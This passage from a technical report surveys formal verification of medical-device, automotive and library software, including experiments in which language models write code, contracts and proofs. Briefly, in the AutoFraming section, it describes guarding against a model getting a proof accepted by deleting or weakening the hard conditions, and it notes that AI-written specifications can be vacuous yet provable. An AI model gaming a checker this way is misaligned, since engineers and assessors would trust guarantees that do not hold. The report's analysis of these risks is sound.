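The model consisted of state machines for the user interface, the pump controller and the alarms, along with a simplified patient who presses the button when the pain gets bad enough. The team used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems, to look for deadlocks and violations of the safety requirements. One property they checked was that whenever the air reading exceeds its limit, the alarm is active and the pump speed is zero.

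*An Approach to Reviewing Software in Medical Devices*, an earlier study of the same kind of pump by Jetley, Iyer and Jones, also examined code. The researchers started with a specification that had 292 situations and 21 possible events, and a prototype of about 20,000 lines of C that implemented it. They checked a model of the specification, then used a tool to extract simplified models from the code and looked for the same errors there. They found 46 errors, five of which could have led to a hazard. Most were mistakes in the specification that had carried over into the code. When the researchers corrected 45 of them, the extracted models changed in only 39 cases, so the simplification had hidden the other six corrections.

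The specification was also much more abstract than a real product. It had events for a "correct dose" and an "incorrect dose", whereas on a real device a nurse enters a number. Jetley and colleagues judged the model "too abstract to be of much use to the manufacturers" except as a high-level design.

The project later moved on to software for the pump. According to the FDA, engineers are meant to verify a model, derive the software from it and prove that the software conforms to the model. The agency's list of publications, which ends in 2014, includes a 2011 paper on developing the pump software this way. By 2010 the FDA had also invited manufacturers to use the project's safety model, according to *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Pump Risks*.

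There is no public sign that any manufacturer based a product on the project's pump model. Arney and colleagues had foreseen several of the difficulties. They would have to show that formal methods made development faster and cheaper, and find a manufacturer willing to let them compare the model with a real pump. The available tools hardly worked together, and the researchers could not build a model for every type of device. The project's safety requirements remained in use longer than its model, because other researchers later checked commercial pumps against them.

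### Static analysis of failed devices

The FDA also had a practical reason to analyse finished code. If it doubts a manufacturer's explanation of a device failure, it can investigate for itself, but reading unfamiliar software by hand takes a long time. Jetley and Paul Anderson of the tool vendor GrammaTech described this problem in an article excerpted in GrammaTech's *FDA’s Use of CodeSonar® Detailed in Embedded Systems Design*.

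In one investigation, the FDA ran GrammaTech's analyser, CodeSonar, on the 200,000 lines of code in a widely used device that had failed. CodeSonar found 82 of the 118 bugs that the manufacturer knew of from complaints, and 45 others that nobody had reported (Anderson, *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects*, Medical Design Briefs, 2011). Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* describes what may be the same case, in which the FDA found more than 100 defects in 210 person-hours.

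This is a good result for an investigator, although CodeSonar, a bug finder, missed 36 of the known bugs. FDA researchers also looked at verifiers. In *A Formal Methods-based verification approach to medical device software analysis*, Jones, Jetley and Abraham (2010) explored using abstract interpretation to prove that device code is free of certain run-time errors. Abraham worked for MathWorks, which sells a tool for this purpose.

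In April 2010 the FDA offered pump makers a voluntary review of their software before they applied for clearance, according to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. Jetley told Medical Device Network that the device industry had not embraced static analysis and formal methods as much as the car, aerospace and rail industries had. But Jetley also said that the FDA "will not mandate the use of a particular technique for software verification".

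### Faults in commercial pumps

The studies of user interfaces produced the most striking results. In *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014) translated the C++ source code for a real infusion pump's interface by hand into the language of PVS, a theorem prover. The team, which included two FDA researchers, then tried to prove that the interface followed basic principles of safe design, such as giving the user proper feedback, and found four faults.

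| Number entered | What the pump did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100.1 | Registered 1001 | It ignored the decimal point once the display had reached 100 |
| 200.1 | Rejected the entry with the message "HIGH" | It read 2001, above its limit of 1200 |
| 9.9.1 | Registered 9.91 | It ignored the second decimal point without a warning |
| 10.09 | Registered 10 | It allowed only one decimal place between 10 and 100 |

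The first fault is the most dangerous. Each time the user pressed a digit, the pump multiplied the displayed number by ten and added the digit. When a user entered 100.1, the pump displayed 100 after the first three digits, ignored the decimal point, and then turned the final 1 into 10 × 100 + 1 = 1001. Because the pump accepted numbers up to 1200, it would register any entry from 100.1 to 120.0 with one decimal place as ten times the intended amount.

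Masci and colleagues confirmed that the faults were real. They entered the same numbers on another manufacturer's pump and saw similar problems. The pump whose code they analysed is no longer on sale in the United States.

A tool that only rules out run-time errors would have missed the first fault, because 1001 is a valid number. The researchers found it by asking what a user would expect.

In *Verification of User Interface Software* (2016), Harrison, Masci and colleagues studied another commercial pump, the Alaris GP, without access to its code. They built a model from the manual, simulations and the device itself. Their first version, for a model checker, represented quantities such as the infusion rate as whole numbers from 0 to 7. This was enough to check how the pump changed modes, but not how a nurse would enter a number such as 99.9, and the checks still took about 90 minutes. The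 team therefore switched to PVS for the full number entry system.

The study checked nine requirements, five of them from draft FDA documents that came out of the Generic Infusion Pump project. The theorem prover PVS proved four of those five. The fifth requires that changing a setting take at least two steps, so that one accidental key press cannot alter the treatment. This held for the volume and the time, but for the infusion rate only if the nurse had locked the rate first.

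One of the remaining requirements was that users should be able to reverse any step in entering a number. The pump did not always allow this, because the "up" and "down" keys changed the rate by 0.1 below 100 but by 1 from 100. If the rate was 99.9 and the nurse pressed "up" and then "down", the pump went to 100 and then to 99. Later firmware fixed this, though Harrison and colleagues do not attribute the fix to their work.

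The method required skill with two tools. Harrison and colleagues used simulation and expert users to compare the model with the real pump, but did not prove that the two matched. They think it unrealistic for regulators to build such models and would prefer manufacturers to submit the models with their products.

### Defect rates at Philips Healthcare

Philips Healthcare used a commercial method called Analytical Software Design (ASD) for parts of its X-ray systems, which guide surgeons during minimally invasive operations. Engineers fill in tables that specify how a component responds to every event in every state. A tool translates the tables into a formal model, checks it with a model checker that the engineers never see, and generates the code. The model checker looks for a fixed set of problems, such as a deadlock or a call that another component does not allow at that moment.

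*Evaluating the effect of a lightweight formal technique in industry* (Osaiweran, Schuts and colleagues, 2015) reports defect counts for two units that a team of five developed in 2011. Each unit contained both generated and handwritten code, so the two kinds of code can be compared within the same project.

| Unit | Type of code | Lines | Defects | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
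| Control of X-ray requests | Generated | 14,006 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Control of X-ray requests | Handwritten | 5,784 | 10 | 1.73 |
| Links to other subsystems | Generated | 25,238 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Links to other subsystems | Handwritten | 9,489 | 18 | 1.90 |
| Both | Generated | 39,244 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Both | Handwritten | 15,273 | 28 | 1.83 |

Overall, the handwritten code had about five times as many defects per line as the generated code. But the two kinds did different jobs. The generated code made control decisions, while the handwritten code processed data and connected the generated parts to the rest of the system. Osaiweran and colleagues also did not count errors that engineers fixed while joining the two kinds of code.

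Measuring defects per line also favours generated code, because a generator often produces more lines than a programmer would write for the same task. In another project that Osaiweran and colleagues review, the developers estimated that 8,000 generated lines were equivalent to 3,500 handwritten ones. If the same ratio applied at Philips, the generated code would have 0.82 defects per 1,000 equivalent lines overall, less than half the rate of the handwritten code. In the unit that controls X-ray requests, however, the rate would rise to 2.12, which is higher than the handwritten code's 1.73. The generated code's overall advantage would then come entirely from the other unit, whose behaviour was much simpler.

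The 13 defects in the generated code for X-ray requests were cases of unintended behaviour, such as an X-ray that stopped when it should have resumed after the user had pressed and released several pedals. None was a deadlock or a forbidden call, which the tool had checked for. The tool could not check requirements specific to X-ray machines, so Philips had to find these defects by testing. Seven were in one complicated component, and four of those arose because an engineer had forgotten to update a stored value before a change of state.

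The team had little experience with formal methods and learned the tool in a one-week course. Learning to design for it took considerably longer, because their usual object-oriented designs did not suit it. Some components were unexpectedly hard to check. One had only two states of its own, but because events could arrive in its queue in any order, the model checker had to explore 44 million combinations, which took nearly two hours.

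Philips stopped testing the internal structure of the generated code but still tested each unit from the outside. This resembles the third degree of adoption, in which a company omits tests because of a proof. However, the tool proved general properties, not that each unit met its requirements. Osaiweran and colleagues also do not report that a regulator or notified body accepted the omission.

In an earlier paper on their work at Philips, Osaiweran and colleagues noted that very few publications describe a company's second or later use of a formal method. A first project shows that a team can learn the method, but the next team's decision about whether to use it gives a clearer indication of whether it is worth keeping.

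### Devices built with verified software

Philips developed the two units for a commercial product line, so their code probably reached hospitals. However, the defect figures come from the company's own pre-release tests and do not show whether patients were safer.

Miracor's PiCSO Impulse System, a heart treatment device, is the clearest case of a verifier applied to software used on patients. Its engineers ran Polyspace Code Prover, an abstract-interpretation tool, on about 25,000 lines of old and new code before each scheduled code review. The tool found possible divisions by zero and buffer errors in the older code. According to MathWorks' *Miracor Eliminates Run-Time Errors and Reduces Testing Time*, doctors have used the device to treat patients in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Hungary. MathWorks sells the tool, but its account is specific enough to be good evidence of the first degree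 of adoption, which is ruling out run-time errors.

The Swedish company Scandinavian Real Heart wrote all the software for an artificial heart in Ada and SPARK. Ignell, an engineer at the company, lists what it had proved in a 2019 slide deck, *Software for a Total Artificial Heart*, including that the program never reads outside an array and that settings such as the heart rate stay within their limits. Ignell expected proof to reduce testing and code review, but warned that contracts were "really hard" to write unless they were trivial.

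The company was still developing the artificial heart and had not tested it in humans. To save money, it had not yet imposed formal safety requirements on its development process. It could therefore decide for itself how much testing a proof replaced.

According to AdaCore, the University of Virginia's LifeFlow heart pump used SPARK to control the magnetic bearings that hold its moving part in place. Healthcare Global's *INTRODUCING* calls the pump a prototype. AdaCore also reports that Hillrom, an established device maker, decided to move its electrocardiogram analysis software from C++ to Ada and SPARK. A Hillrom engineer and a colleague from AdaCore also argued for SPARK (Noffke and Ochem, in *Ada and SPARK*). Neither account establishes which Hillrom products contain proved code or what the company proved about it.

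Academic benchmarks are further from commercial development. Researchers have modelled pacemakers and haemodialysis machines many times, often from a shared specification so that several teams can try their methods on the same problem. Arcaini and colleagues' haemodialysis model is one example. This work helps researchers compare methods and shows that engineers can state realistic medical requirements precisely. But the researchers start with a fixed specification and no old code, and they do not have to get a product approved. The prototype that Jetley and colleagues analysed had about 20,000 lines of code, whereas Jones and colleagues put real infusion pumps at more than 170,000.

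### Implants and the cost of a recall

Some advocates think proof makes the most sense for implants. Runtime Verification's *The Future of Safety for Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2026) argues that a software recall of an implant can mean surgery to remove it. Devices may stay in the body for ten to fifteen years, and doctors may at first mistake a slightly wrong dose or heartbeat interval for worsening disease. The company sells formal verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

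Its main figures are also old. It reports that between 1990 and 2000, firmware-related recalls affected more than 200,000 pacemakers and implantable defibrillators in the United States and made up 41% of recalls of these devices. These figures show that software faults were a serious problem, but they don't show how many patients needed surgery or how many of the faults a proof would have caught. Doctors can now update the firmware of some pacemakers by radio during a clinic visit.

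The financial argument depends heavily on whether an update is possible. Leaving aside the harm to patients, proof pays for itself if:

> reduction in the probability of a recall × number of patients × cost per patient > cost of the proof

Suppose that a proof costs $2 million and 50,000 patients have the implant. If a recall means surgery at $20,000 per patient, it costs $1 billion, and the proof pays for itself if it reduces the probability of a recall by 0.2 percentage points. If each patient needs only a $200 clinic visit, the recall costs $10 million, and the proof has to reduce the probability by 20 points. For a start-up with 200 patients, even surgery would cost only $4 million, so the reduction would have to be 50 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why the financial argument for a proof is strongest for widely used implants that doctors cannot update from outside the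 body.

Small companies have an advantage because they can choose a language such as SPARK before they have much code, as Scandinavian Real Heart did. But they may have only a few programmers, and Ignell found that writing the first contracts took a lot of time and that help with SPARK was hard to find online.

Long approval cycles make software harder to change, because rewriting it after clinical trials have begun means repeating tests and perhaps delaying approval. Miracor was already treating patients while seeking FDA approval. Running an analyser on its existing code was much less disruptive than translating it into SPARK would have been.

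Arney and colleagues hoped that a recognised reference model would simplify verification for manufacturers. Under its current guidance, the FDA still asks makers of high-risk devices for their unit test reports. An implant maker has to produce those reports even if it also uses formal proof, so it must justify the added cost by the faults and recalls it expects the proof to prevent.

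## Measured comparisons of proof and testing

A manufacturer that has to produce unit tests anyway needs to know what a proof would add, but few researchers have measured this by running both methods on the same software. In the largest comparison, model checking did best on control logic with a limited number of states, and testing did best on models of continuous physical processes. In several of the studies, engineers spent far longer writing requirements as formulas than the tools took to check them.

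### Faults found and faults missed

*Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul et al., 2019) compares the two methods on 11 Simulink models. An aerospace and defence company had built the models, written 92 requirements for them and planted faults of kinds it knew from past projects. The company uses the collection to evaluate vendors' tools and does not tell the vendors where the faults are.

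The testing program searched for inputs that would break a requirement. It started with a random input, ran the model and scored how close the result came to a violation. For example, if an output has to stay within 0.01 of its target and strays by 0.008, the score is 0.002. A negative score means a violation. The program then changed the input slightly, kept the change if the score fell, and repeated this 150 times. Because the search depends on chance, the researchers ran it 30 times for each requirement. For model checking, they used QVTrace, a commercial tool whose maker employed two of the researchers.

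The model checker proved 41 requirements and found violations of 23. The tests found the same 23 violations and 17 more, but could not prove that any requirement held. Together, the two methods settled 81 of the 92 requirements.

The model checker could not translate an autopilot model with 11 requirements because the model included the aircraft's continuous motion. It could analyse a version that left out wind and divided time into steps, but a proof about that version might not hold for the original.

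For another 17 requirements, the tool could at best check a limited number of steps. It failed to complete even one step for six of them and checked the other 11 for roughly 90 to 260 steps without finding a violation, but the tests found violations of nine of those 11. Eight of the nine were in a model of two connected liquid tanks, where violations appeared only after about 500 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers made the tanks smaller and moved the sensors closer together, the violations appeared sooner and the tool found them all. A check that covers a limited number of steps, like BMW's 70-step check of its backup logic, can therefore miss violations unless there is good reason to believe that none would first appear after the last step checked.

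The model checker was much better at analysing a state machine that switches an aircraft to autopilot if, for example, the pilot is not in control. It found all six violations, taking 0.18 seconds on average. The tests also found all six, but no violation appeared in more than 12 of the 30 searches, and two appeared in only one. The code that changes an infusion pump's mode or switches between two steering circuits is more like this state machine than the autopilot.

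The company planted the faults, so the 40 violations don't indicate how many faults ordinary software contains. The tests were also more thorough than most companies' tests, with about 4,500 simulations per requirement. Like the model checker, they needed a formal version of each requirement, so a company that adopted this kind of testing would already have done much of the work that model checking requires. Nejati and colleagues recommend running the model checker first, because it is fast when it works, and then testing the requirements it can neither prove nor refute.

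Scania tried a method that combines proof and testing on its steering software. The tool, LBTest, feeds inputs to the program and builds a model from the responses. A model checker searches this model for violations, and LBTest tries each suspected violation on the real program. If the program behaves correctly, LBTest corrects the model and continues.

Nyberg and colleagues report that the team inserted ten faults into the software. LBTest missed two and Scania's existing tests missed three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the two methods missed different faults, so together they would have caught all ten. LBTest missed changes to boundary values, and the existing tests missed changes to output values.

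Even this result depends on which faults the team chose to insert. A run took about seven hours, which discouraged the team from trying more. The team also left out 11 of the 32 requirements because it could not express them in LBTest's logic. LBTest can't prove that a program is correct, because it learns its model from a limited number of runs. Scania proved some requirements of the steering module in a separate study. But Nyberg and colleagues do not report trying those proofs on the ten faulty versions, which would have compared proof with testing directly.

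### How often the tools reach an answer

A tool that usually runs out of time or memory is of little use to a development team, even if its answers are reliable. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (Westhofen, Berger and Katoen, 2020) measured how often 13 tools could determine whether code met a requirement. The tools checked C code generated from Simulink models of two Ford prototypes, one that decides when to open and close a car's driveline and one that calculates clutch torque. The code had about 3,900 lines and 116 requirements, which the researchers split into 179 properties. Each tool had up to two hours per property.

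| Tool | Properties settled | Main problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| BTC EmbeddedValidator | 80% | Could usually check only a limited number of steps |
| CBMC with induction added | 63% | Ran out of time or memory |
| CBMC | About 20% | Finds violations but does not normally prove their absence |
| Ultimate Taipan | About 20% | Ran out of time or memory |
| ESBMC | 10% | A bug stopped it on 97% of the driveline properties |
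| Eight other open-source tools | 5% at most | Time, memory and bugs; two settled nothing |

BTC EmbeddedValidator, a commercial tool designed for this kind of code, proved 100 properties and found violations of 43 others. Nobody had planted these faults, but the features were prototypes and not safety-critical. The researchers did not measure how many of the 43 violations ordinary tests would have found.

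An addition to CBMC that the researchers called "almost trivial" roughly tripled the number of properties it settled. Control software typically runs in one endless loop, reading inputs, calculating and writing outputs. CBMC follows the loop for only a fixed number of rounds. The researchers added induction, the method used in the PSA cruise-control trial, so that CBMC could also prove properties for every round.

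Results in general competitions may be a poor guide to how a tool performs on car software. The model checker ESBMC has 43 competition awards but settled only a tenth of the properties. The researchers think a different solver would have avoided the bug that stopped it.

Some of the tools also gave conflicting answers for 18 of the 74 clutch properties, mostly because Ultimate Taipan reported violations that no other tool confirmed. Two of the three conflicts for the driveline involved tests of whether floating-point numbers were equal, and the tools may have rounded intermediate results differently. Westhofen and colleagues treated BTC's answers as correct for comparison but did not check the disputed code by hand. An independent checker could confirm only one of the open-source tools' results. A company that wants to drop tests would have to find out which tool was right.

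The researchers used the tool versions available in March 2019, and developers have since fixed some of the bugs, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of what open-source tools can do in 2026. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment with newer versions because confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from releasing Ford's code. A similar obstacle applies to Simulink Design Verifier, MathWorks's commercial model checker for Simulink. Nejati and colleagues left it out of their comparison because, they say, its licence prohibits publishing such results.

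Nyberg and colleagues report that in Scania's fuel gauge study, Simulink Design Verifier took between 1 and 238 seconds to verify each of seven requirements, and less than nine minutes in total. The fuel gauge was simple, so the team still worried about larger systems. Uppaal took 0.2 seconds for a requirement that took Simulink Design Verifier a few seconds at most. But Uppaal took longer to use, because the engineers first had to rebuild the fuel gauge by hand as a network of timed state machines and convert fractional numbers to whole ones. They ran out of time before checking all seven requirements with it.

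The Ford project had similar trouble with requirements. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* reports that roughly half of the written requirements were ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. The researchers also had to formalise requirements separately for Simulink Design Verifier and BTC, which doubled the work and risked slight differences between the two versions. They later built a prototype that translates one description for both tools. A few sentence patterns were enough for more than 90% of the requirements, and by far the most common was "At each time step, [event] holds." Engineers could learn such patterns without studying logic, but they would still have to define each event exactly.

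In slides about the benchmark, Westhofen and colleagues summed up the two-year project with Ford as "Feasible, but improvements are possible!"

### Whether engineers understand the results

When a model checker finds a violation, an engineer has to work out what went wrong. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues studied this at Bosch in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023). They surveyed 41 engineers, 30 of whom found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent formal specifications. They then ran an experiment with 13 engineers who had some knowledge of formal methods.

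The engineers began with a fault in a simple airbag system and saw a model checker's raw output, which consisted of a long formula and a list of variable values at each step. They then watched a video about a tool the researchers had developed to explain such output, and used the tool's explanation to analyse a fault in a Bosch power-steering system. The explanation listed the conflicting requirements and the components they belonged to, and highlighted the steps where the system misbehaved.

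| Number of engineers, out of 13 | Raw output (airbag) | Explained output (steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Identified all the faulty components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the faulty specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason for the fault | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone saw the raw output first and there was no control group. But the steering system was more complex than the airbag system, and the researchers had already highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, so the explanations probably helped. With only 13 people, the study can't show by how much.

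Even with an explanation, four of the 13 engineers did not propose a correct fix. Only four thought they would probably or definitely use the tool in their own projects, while five leaned against it and four had no opinion. Most of the doubts concerned Bosch's existing processes and development tools, which did not fit well with formal methods. Clearer output would not solve that problem, and stricter oversight would solve it only if it led companies to pay for the integration.

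### When a proof pays for itself

These studies do not measure whether proof saves a company money. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), based on interviews in industry and academia, reports that proof often fails a cost-benefit analysis. The interviewees broadly agreed that proof is easier to justify for critical or heavily used components.

 

Suppose a company wants to prove 20 modules like the two Scania modules that Amilon and colleagues verified, and then drop most of their unit tests. The Scania modules took about ten working days each, roughly nine of them spent on the functional contracts, so 20 modules would take about 200 engineer-days. If training five engineers takes another 100 days, and buying and qualifying the tools costs as much as 100 days of work, the upfront cost is equivalent to 400 engineer-days. Only the ten days per module comes from a real project, and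 AI assistance with contracts could reduce it. The other numbers are invented.

After that, the company gains or loses time whenever someone changes a module. If only the code changes, the contracts still apply. The company might save two days of tests and reviews and spend half a day repairing the proof, for a net gain of 1.5 days. If the requirement changes too, engineers also have to rewrite contracts. The company might then save three days but spend five, for a net loss of two. If *r* is the share of changes that alter a requirement, then:

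> changes needed to break even = 400 ÷ (1.5 × (1 − *r*) − 2 × *r*)

| Changes that alter a requirement | Average gain per change | Changes to break even | Time at 20 changes a year | Time at 100 changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 days | 267 | 13 years | 2.7 years |
| 20% | 0.8 days | 500 | 25 years | 5 years |
| 40% | 0.1 days | 4,000 | 200 years | 40 years |

Above about 43%, the company never breaks even. Frequent changes thus make proof more attractive if the requirements are stable and less attractive otherwise. Scania's small weekly changes might suit proof well, but Nyberg and colleagues do not report how many of them alter a requirement.

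Automation would help companies break even sooner. The researchers on the Ford project wanted verification to rerun whenever the requirements, the model or the tools changed, with a specialist looking only at unexpected differences. If such automation cut the repair time after a code change from half a day to a tenth of a day, the company in the middle row would break even after 357 changes instead of 500.

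New software is a better candidate than old software because nobody has written its tests yet. If the company avoided six days of initial test writing per module, the initial effort would fall from 400 days to 280, and the figure in the middle row would fall from 500 changes to 350.

All of this assumes that the company is allowed to drop the tests. If an assessor or the FDA still expects them, the company saves little or nothing and also has to maintain the proofs.

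Proofs that take less work are easier to justify when a company has to keep its tests. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) describes using bounded model checking to look for memory errors in individual functions of embedded operating systems. The median proof took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run, and covered 185 lines of C. An Amazon Web Services team using its own approach had managed about 75 lines per working day, so the same code would have taken it about two and a half days. Even that rate is much faster than at Scania, where writing functional contracts for an 88-line module took two weeks. A company using these proofs would still need nearly all its unit tests, but at 72 minutes each, 20 proofs would take three working days, and preventing a single serious fault could easily justify that time.

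## Experiments with AI-written contracts and proofs

When KTH and Scania researchers formally verified two truck software modules, they spent about 90% of their time on the functional contracts. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do some of this work. In published experiments, they have written code to meet a contract, contracts for existing code and, in October 2026, complete proofs about widely used software.

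### The loop between model and checker

Most of the experiments use the same basic procedure. An engineer gives the model a task, such as writing a function that meets a contract. The model generates an answer, and a compiler and a prover check it. If either rejects the answer, the model receives the error message and tries again until both accept its answer or the budget runs out.

A requirement for Scania's brake lights, which Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024), in *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, give as an example, shows how this works. Put into words, the formal version is roughly this:

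> If the truck is in normal operation or a limited emergency mode, and the supply voltage is not low, *enabled* is true when the function returns.

Suppose the model writes a function that enables the lights only in normal operation. The proof fails, and the prover reports the condition it could not establish. The model adds the emergency mode, and the proof succeeds.

Mistakes in a proof do little harm because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof, however plausible it looks. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models.

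But the checker compares the code only with the contract. A function that kept the brake lights on all the time would also satisfy the condition above, which doesn't cover when they must be off. Scania's module has 17 formal conditions, and another may well rule out such a function. If the engineers had left that condition out, the checker would accept the function.

The risk grows when the model writes the specification too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. When the model translated the statement into formal language, it declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A contract can go wrong the same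 way if its precondition describes a situation that never occurs.

AI-written formal statements often compile but misstate what they are meant to express. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. In another study, language models used to check AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the faults.

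### Truck software at Scania

Patil and colleagues wanted engineers to write only specifications, with a language model writing the code and proof replacing testing. They tried a simple version on three production modules of 150 to 400 lines of C, which warn of low steering fluid, control the brake lights and activate the backup power steering. The models received every combination of broad requirements, detailed requirements and formal contracts.

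The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are far weaker than the models available in 2026, and did not return errors to the models for another attempt. They still concluded that the models could generate formally correct code. However, people wrote the formal contracts by hand, and the researchers replaced the modules' connections to the rest of the truck's software with ordinary variables. They also compared the generated programs with Scania's own code, because a program can satisfy an incomplete contract and still behave differently from the original.

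*VeCoGen* (2024), from the same group, added the feedback loop. The tool solved 13 of 15 programming-competition problems, each with a proof that the C code met its specification. Such problems come with precise statements of what the program must do, which Scania's modules often lacked.

AI-generated code also broke rules that the contracts did not express. These violations helped shape the 17 rules for module interactions that Amilon and colleagues published in 2026. In a preliminary experiment, two language models then wrote new versions of the steering-fluid and gearbox modules that passed all the researchers' checks. This is a good result, but people still wrote the contracts, which takes more work than writing the code.

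### Contracts for existing C code

*AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses a language model to help write the contracts. It focuses on frame conditions, which state what memory a function may change, which inputs affect the new values and which areas of memory must not overlap.

One example is a function that adds two neighbouring numbers and stores the sum wherever the caller chooses. It copies the first number to that place and then adds the second. With 3 and 5, it should store 8. But if the caller asks for the sum in the second number's place, the function overwrites the 5 with a 3 before reading it, and stores 6. An earlier AI tool had written a contract that allowed this call, because it lacked a precondition that the memory for the sum must be separate from the memory for the two numbers. The prover Frama-C verified every condition in that contract.

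AutoFraming uses a conventional program analysis, rather than the language model, to work out which memory the function reads and writes and to produce the frame conditions. The model writes the rest of the contract around them and uses Frama-C's messages to repair it. The tool rejects any attempt that deletes or weakens the frame conditions, so the model can't get a proof accepted by removing the difficult part.

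Zhou and colleagues report percentages that correspond to error-free frame conditions for 78 of 84 functions from real systems, compared with about 28 for the best earlier tool. On 51 academic examples, the number rose from 41 to 49. None of this was specifically vehicle code.

Frame conditions suit automation because the code determines which memory a function touches. A functional contract states what the function is supposed to do, so it has to come from a source other than the code. If a model derives it from faulty code, the contract may describe the fault as correct behaviour. Scania's engineers ran the same risk when they read the code to find out what it was supposed to do.

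Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, proposes having an AI model generate the code and its contract together from plain-language requirements. This avoids mismatches between the two, as well as program structures that provers handle badly. But if the model misreads a requirement, it could put the same mistake in both, and the proof would still succeed.

### Robot controllers in Java

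Wei, Zhu and colleagues (June 2026) published FORGE, a pipeline for checking AI-generated safety-critical software. A language model writes Java from a list of requirements, and conventional tools turn the Java into formal models for three verifiers. Dafny checks individual functions against contracts. FDR4 searches the possible sequences of events for problems such as deadlocks. Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks that certain properties hold in every state of the controller. Each failure becomes an instruction for the language model's next attempt.

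The researchers ran FORGE five times on each of three controllers, for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. All 15 runs produced fully verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. When the researchers returned only the compiler's errors, every run failed verification, so the improvement came from the verifiers' messages and not simply from trying again.

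The controllers were small, with at most 618 lines. Wei and colleagues also had to write the structured requirements themselves, including 81 for the gas-leak robot, because the existing descriptions were too loose or had the wrong form. A car maker would have to do the same, and also either rewrite its C code or build similar tools for C.

Developers who use FORGE don't have to read the formal models. That removes a reason for engineers to avoid formal methods, but it could make an assessor's work harder. In NVIDIA's process, by contrast, a reviewer reads each contract and compares it with the system specification. Wei and colleagues describe their evidence only as a step toward certification.

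### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project, which was unrelated to vehicles. The company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test thus contains a simple specification that no input should cause a crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into formal statements about every input smaller than 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Fuzzing could never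 try every possible input, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts their total length at about 180 million lines, including around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody could review that much, so confidence in the result depends on the kernel and on the statements it checked. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Anthropic is publishing specifications for some targets that Claude could not prove.

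The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover dynamically linked code or hardware faults. A braking controller typically shares its processor with other tasks, reads sensor values that change while it runs, and never exits. The method would fit more easily in a car's entertainment system or a networked medical device, where a library might decode a file or message that an attacker prepared.

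People often compare such projects with seL4, an operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and runs to 200,000 lines. The Anthropic project took a few weeks. Even if all 15 people who signed Anthropic's post had worked on it full-time for a month, that would be little more than one person-year, not counting the cost of computing or any earlier work on tools.

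seL4's engineers proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's proofs rule out crashes. This is roughly the difference between the Platinum and Silver levels in AdaCore and Thales' scheme for SPARK. Claude's proofs have the advantage of covering the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86 processors, which are more complicated. Experts guided the AI models in that work.

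Claude went further with zlib, a compression method, and proved that the Linux kernel's version conforms to the published specification. This is closer to the seL4 proof, and it was possible partly because engineers had long agreed on what the software should do.

Where no exact specification exists, researchers have had to test the formal description itself. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it met a formal definition. The researchers then compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results matched for 99.95% of them. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy 4,071 functions of the standard interpreter into the proof language Lean. They tested each copy on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A truck maker could similarly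 check an AI-written contract against recorded driving data, though this would expose only mistakes that showed up in the recordings.

### Which barriers AI lowers

AI has helped most by reducing the effort of writing proofs. The work on 239 programs took a few weeks, which a team of human experts could not have matched, and nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a special language first. When a company wants to prove that its software is free of run-time errors, the cost of writing the proofs may soon matter much less than the cost of adapting the method to its processors and operating system.

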